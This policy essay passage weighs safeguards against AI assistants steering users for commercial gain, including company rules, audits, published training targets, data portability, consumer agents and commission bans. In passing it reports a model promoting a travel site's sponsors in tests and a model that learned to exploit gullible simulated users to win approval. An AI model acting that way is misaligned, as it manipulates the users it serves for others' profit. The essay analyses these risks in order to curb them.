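Anthropic states in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 that it doesn't want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake, or to encourage reliance that users wouldn't endorse on reflection. Businesses that deploy Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against users' basic interests.

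Such rules give employees and outside testers a standard to hold the company to. They can also have some legal force, since a company that secretly breaks its public promises may be deceiving its customers. But the company can rewrite the rules, as OpenAI has repeatedly done with its advertising rules, and users have no obvious way to enforce them.

The rules also leave gaps. OpenAI's rule on revenue covers money for OpenAI and other model providers, but not for a travel site's sponsors, like those GPT-5.1 promoted in the flight tests. A rule for the model also doesn't bind the people who decide where to put the upgrade button or when free users reach their limit.

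A company that means to keep a promise could put it in its contract with users. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) develops a legal framework for evaluating AI agents based on "observable contractual loyalty". If a contract stated that no payment would affect the order of recommendations, testers would have a specific promise to check and a cheated user would have a clearer claim. But the company would still write the contract and could leave out the promises most likely to cost it money.

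### Audits and published targets

Auditors could find much that outside testers can't, provided they are independent. If the provider picks and pays them, they face the same pressure as the credit rating agencies that overrated mortgage-backed securities. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and fund them through a levy on providers. Lange wants reviews of how well companies monitor harm to users to be done by people who have no commercial tie to the company, can access its training data and have the authority to publish what they find. Audits of commercial steering need the same conditions. Small providers would struggle with the cost, so the requirement might start with assistants above a certain number of users.

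Providers could also publish their optimisation targets, meaning every measure they use to train a model or choose between versions. Lange's distinctions help in interpreting these targets. Measures that track users' benefit create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to that benefit, and using them becomes disloyal if the company knows they are misleading but keeps them because correcting them would reduce engagement. Targets for retention or revenue create a conflict from the start. If a companion app disclosed that it chose its goodbye messages by how long people stayed afterwards, the purpose of those messages would be clear.

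A provider could still publish a list of targets that looks innocent. For example, user approval was the only training target for the model that learned to exploit a gullible 2% of its simulated users. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that capable systems tend to achieve the goals people can measure at the expense of those they can't. Published targets are therefore most useful to auditors who can compare them with what happens to users. Publishing them also carries a risk, because sellers could study the list for ways to exploit the assistant.

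### Leaving, and sending someone else

Data portability, the right to take one's data to another provider, would make competition work better. In the earlier example, a user put up with advice that cost her up to $30 a year more than a rival's because switching meant losing her assistant's memory. If she could take all but $5 worth of that memory with her, she would put up with only $5 in extra costs. Portability doesn't help a user who never discovers that her advice is bad. A provider could also comply by exporting a long transcript that leaves out everything it had inferred about the user. If the file does contain those inferences, the next provider can use them to manipulate her as well as to help her.

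A right to use one's own agent would make obstructing customers less profitable. In *Consumer Agents*, Van Loo (2026) argues that the technology for an AI shopping assistant that finds and buys the best deals has long existed, and that businesses have stifled such tools with lawsuits and technical barriers. The right could require a shop to admit any agent that identifies itself, has the customer's permission and does only what the customer could do herself.

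Shops have legitimate concerns about automated tools. The law firm Freshfields, summarising the EU's review of consumer law, notes that some traders might want to keep these tools out because customers could dispute contracts they had never agreed to. Shops would also need to limit traffic and stop thieves. The right could allow checks for these purposes as long as the shop applied them equally to joining and leaving. A shop that earned less from ads because agents ignored them might also raise its prices.

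A legal right for AI agents to access shops does not ensure that they work for the consumer. If an agent's provider took commissions, a law that opened every shop to the agent would mostly help the provider collect them. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, are developing agents meant to be loyal to consumers. The lab's *Loyal Agents* warns that companies can optimise agents for vendors or hidden incentives.

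### Which safeguards belong together?

| Safeguard | Incentive it changes | Evidence | Likely evasion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty | Makes conflicted advice legally risky | Annuity sales shifted when a duty was in prospect | Small biases that nobody can prove | Litigation and uncertainty about what loyalty requires |
| Commission ban | Removes sellers' payments for recommendations | British sales moved away from products that had paid high commissions | Payments under other names, in-house products | Fees that deter poorer users |
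| Ads kept apart from answers | Stops ad income from rewarding biased answers | Indirect: placement alone changed few choices | Influence through training or framing | Lower ad revenue |
| Company's own rules | Puts the company's reputation at stake | Little evidence that they restrain a company under financial pressure | Rewriting them | Low |
| Audits and published targets | Raises the chance of getting caught | Outside tests have found steering, but compulsory audits are untried | Friendly auditors, innocent-looking targets | Staff time, exposure of trade secrets |
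| Data portability | Makes it less profitable to exploit users who could leave | Mostly theoretical for assistants | Incomplete or unusable files | Privacy risks |
| Right to use one's own agent | Makes obstruction less profitable | Agents got through most data brokers' forms | Pages that agents can't navigate | Fraud checks, extra traffic |

A commission ban and a duty of loyalty work well together for advice about what to buy. In the phone-plan example, a ban would remove the comparison site's reason to hide the $12 plan. If the site belonged to the network that sells the $30 plan, there would be no commission to ban, but a duty of loyalty would still apply. The ban also makes the duty easier to enforce, because removing the largest temptations leaves the regulator with fewer cases to prove.

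A free assistant that carries ads needs both the barrier and the audits. Without audits, users have only the company's word that the barrier exists. The barrier also has to be clear, because otherwise auditors could find that advertising had affected the model's training and have no rule to hold the company to. Published targets would extend the same scrutiny to companion apps, where a commission ban would do almost nothing because no seller is paying.

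Customers' right to use their own agent should come with portability, and the agent's provider should owe them a duty of loyalty. They could then get past a shop's obstacles without depending on a new intermediary they couldn't trust or easily leave.

If legislators could pass only one of these measures, a ban on payments for recommendations would be a sensible choice. It is narrow enough to enforce with ordinary financial records, and it protects people who never suspect that their assistant is steering them. Khan and Pozen's warning about complacency would still apply, because the ban would not address manipulative goodbyes or difficult cancellations.
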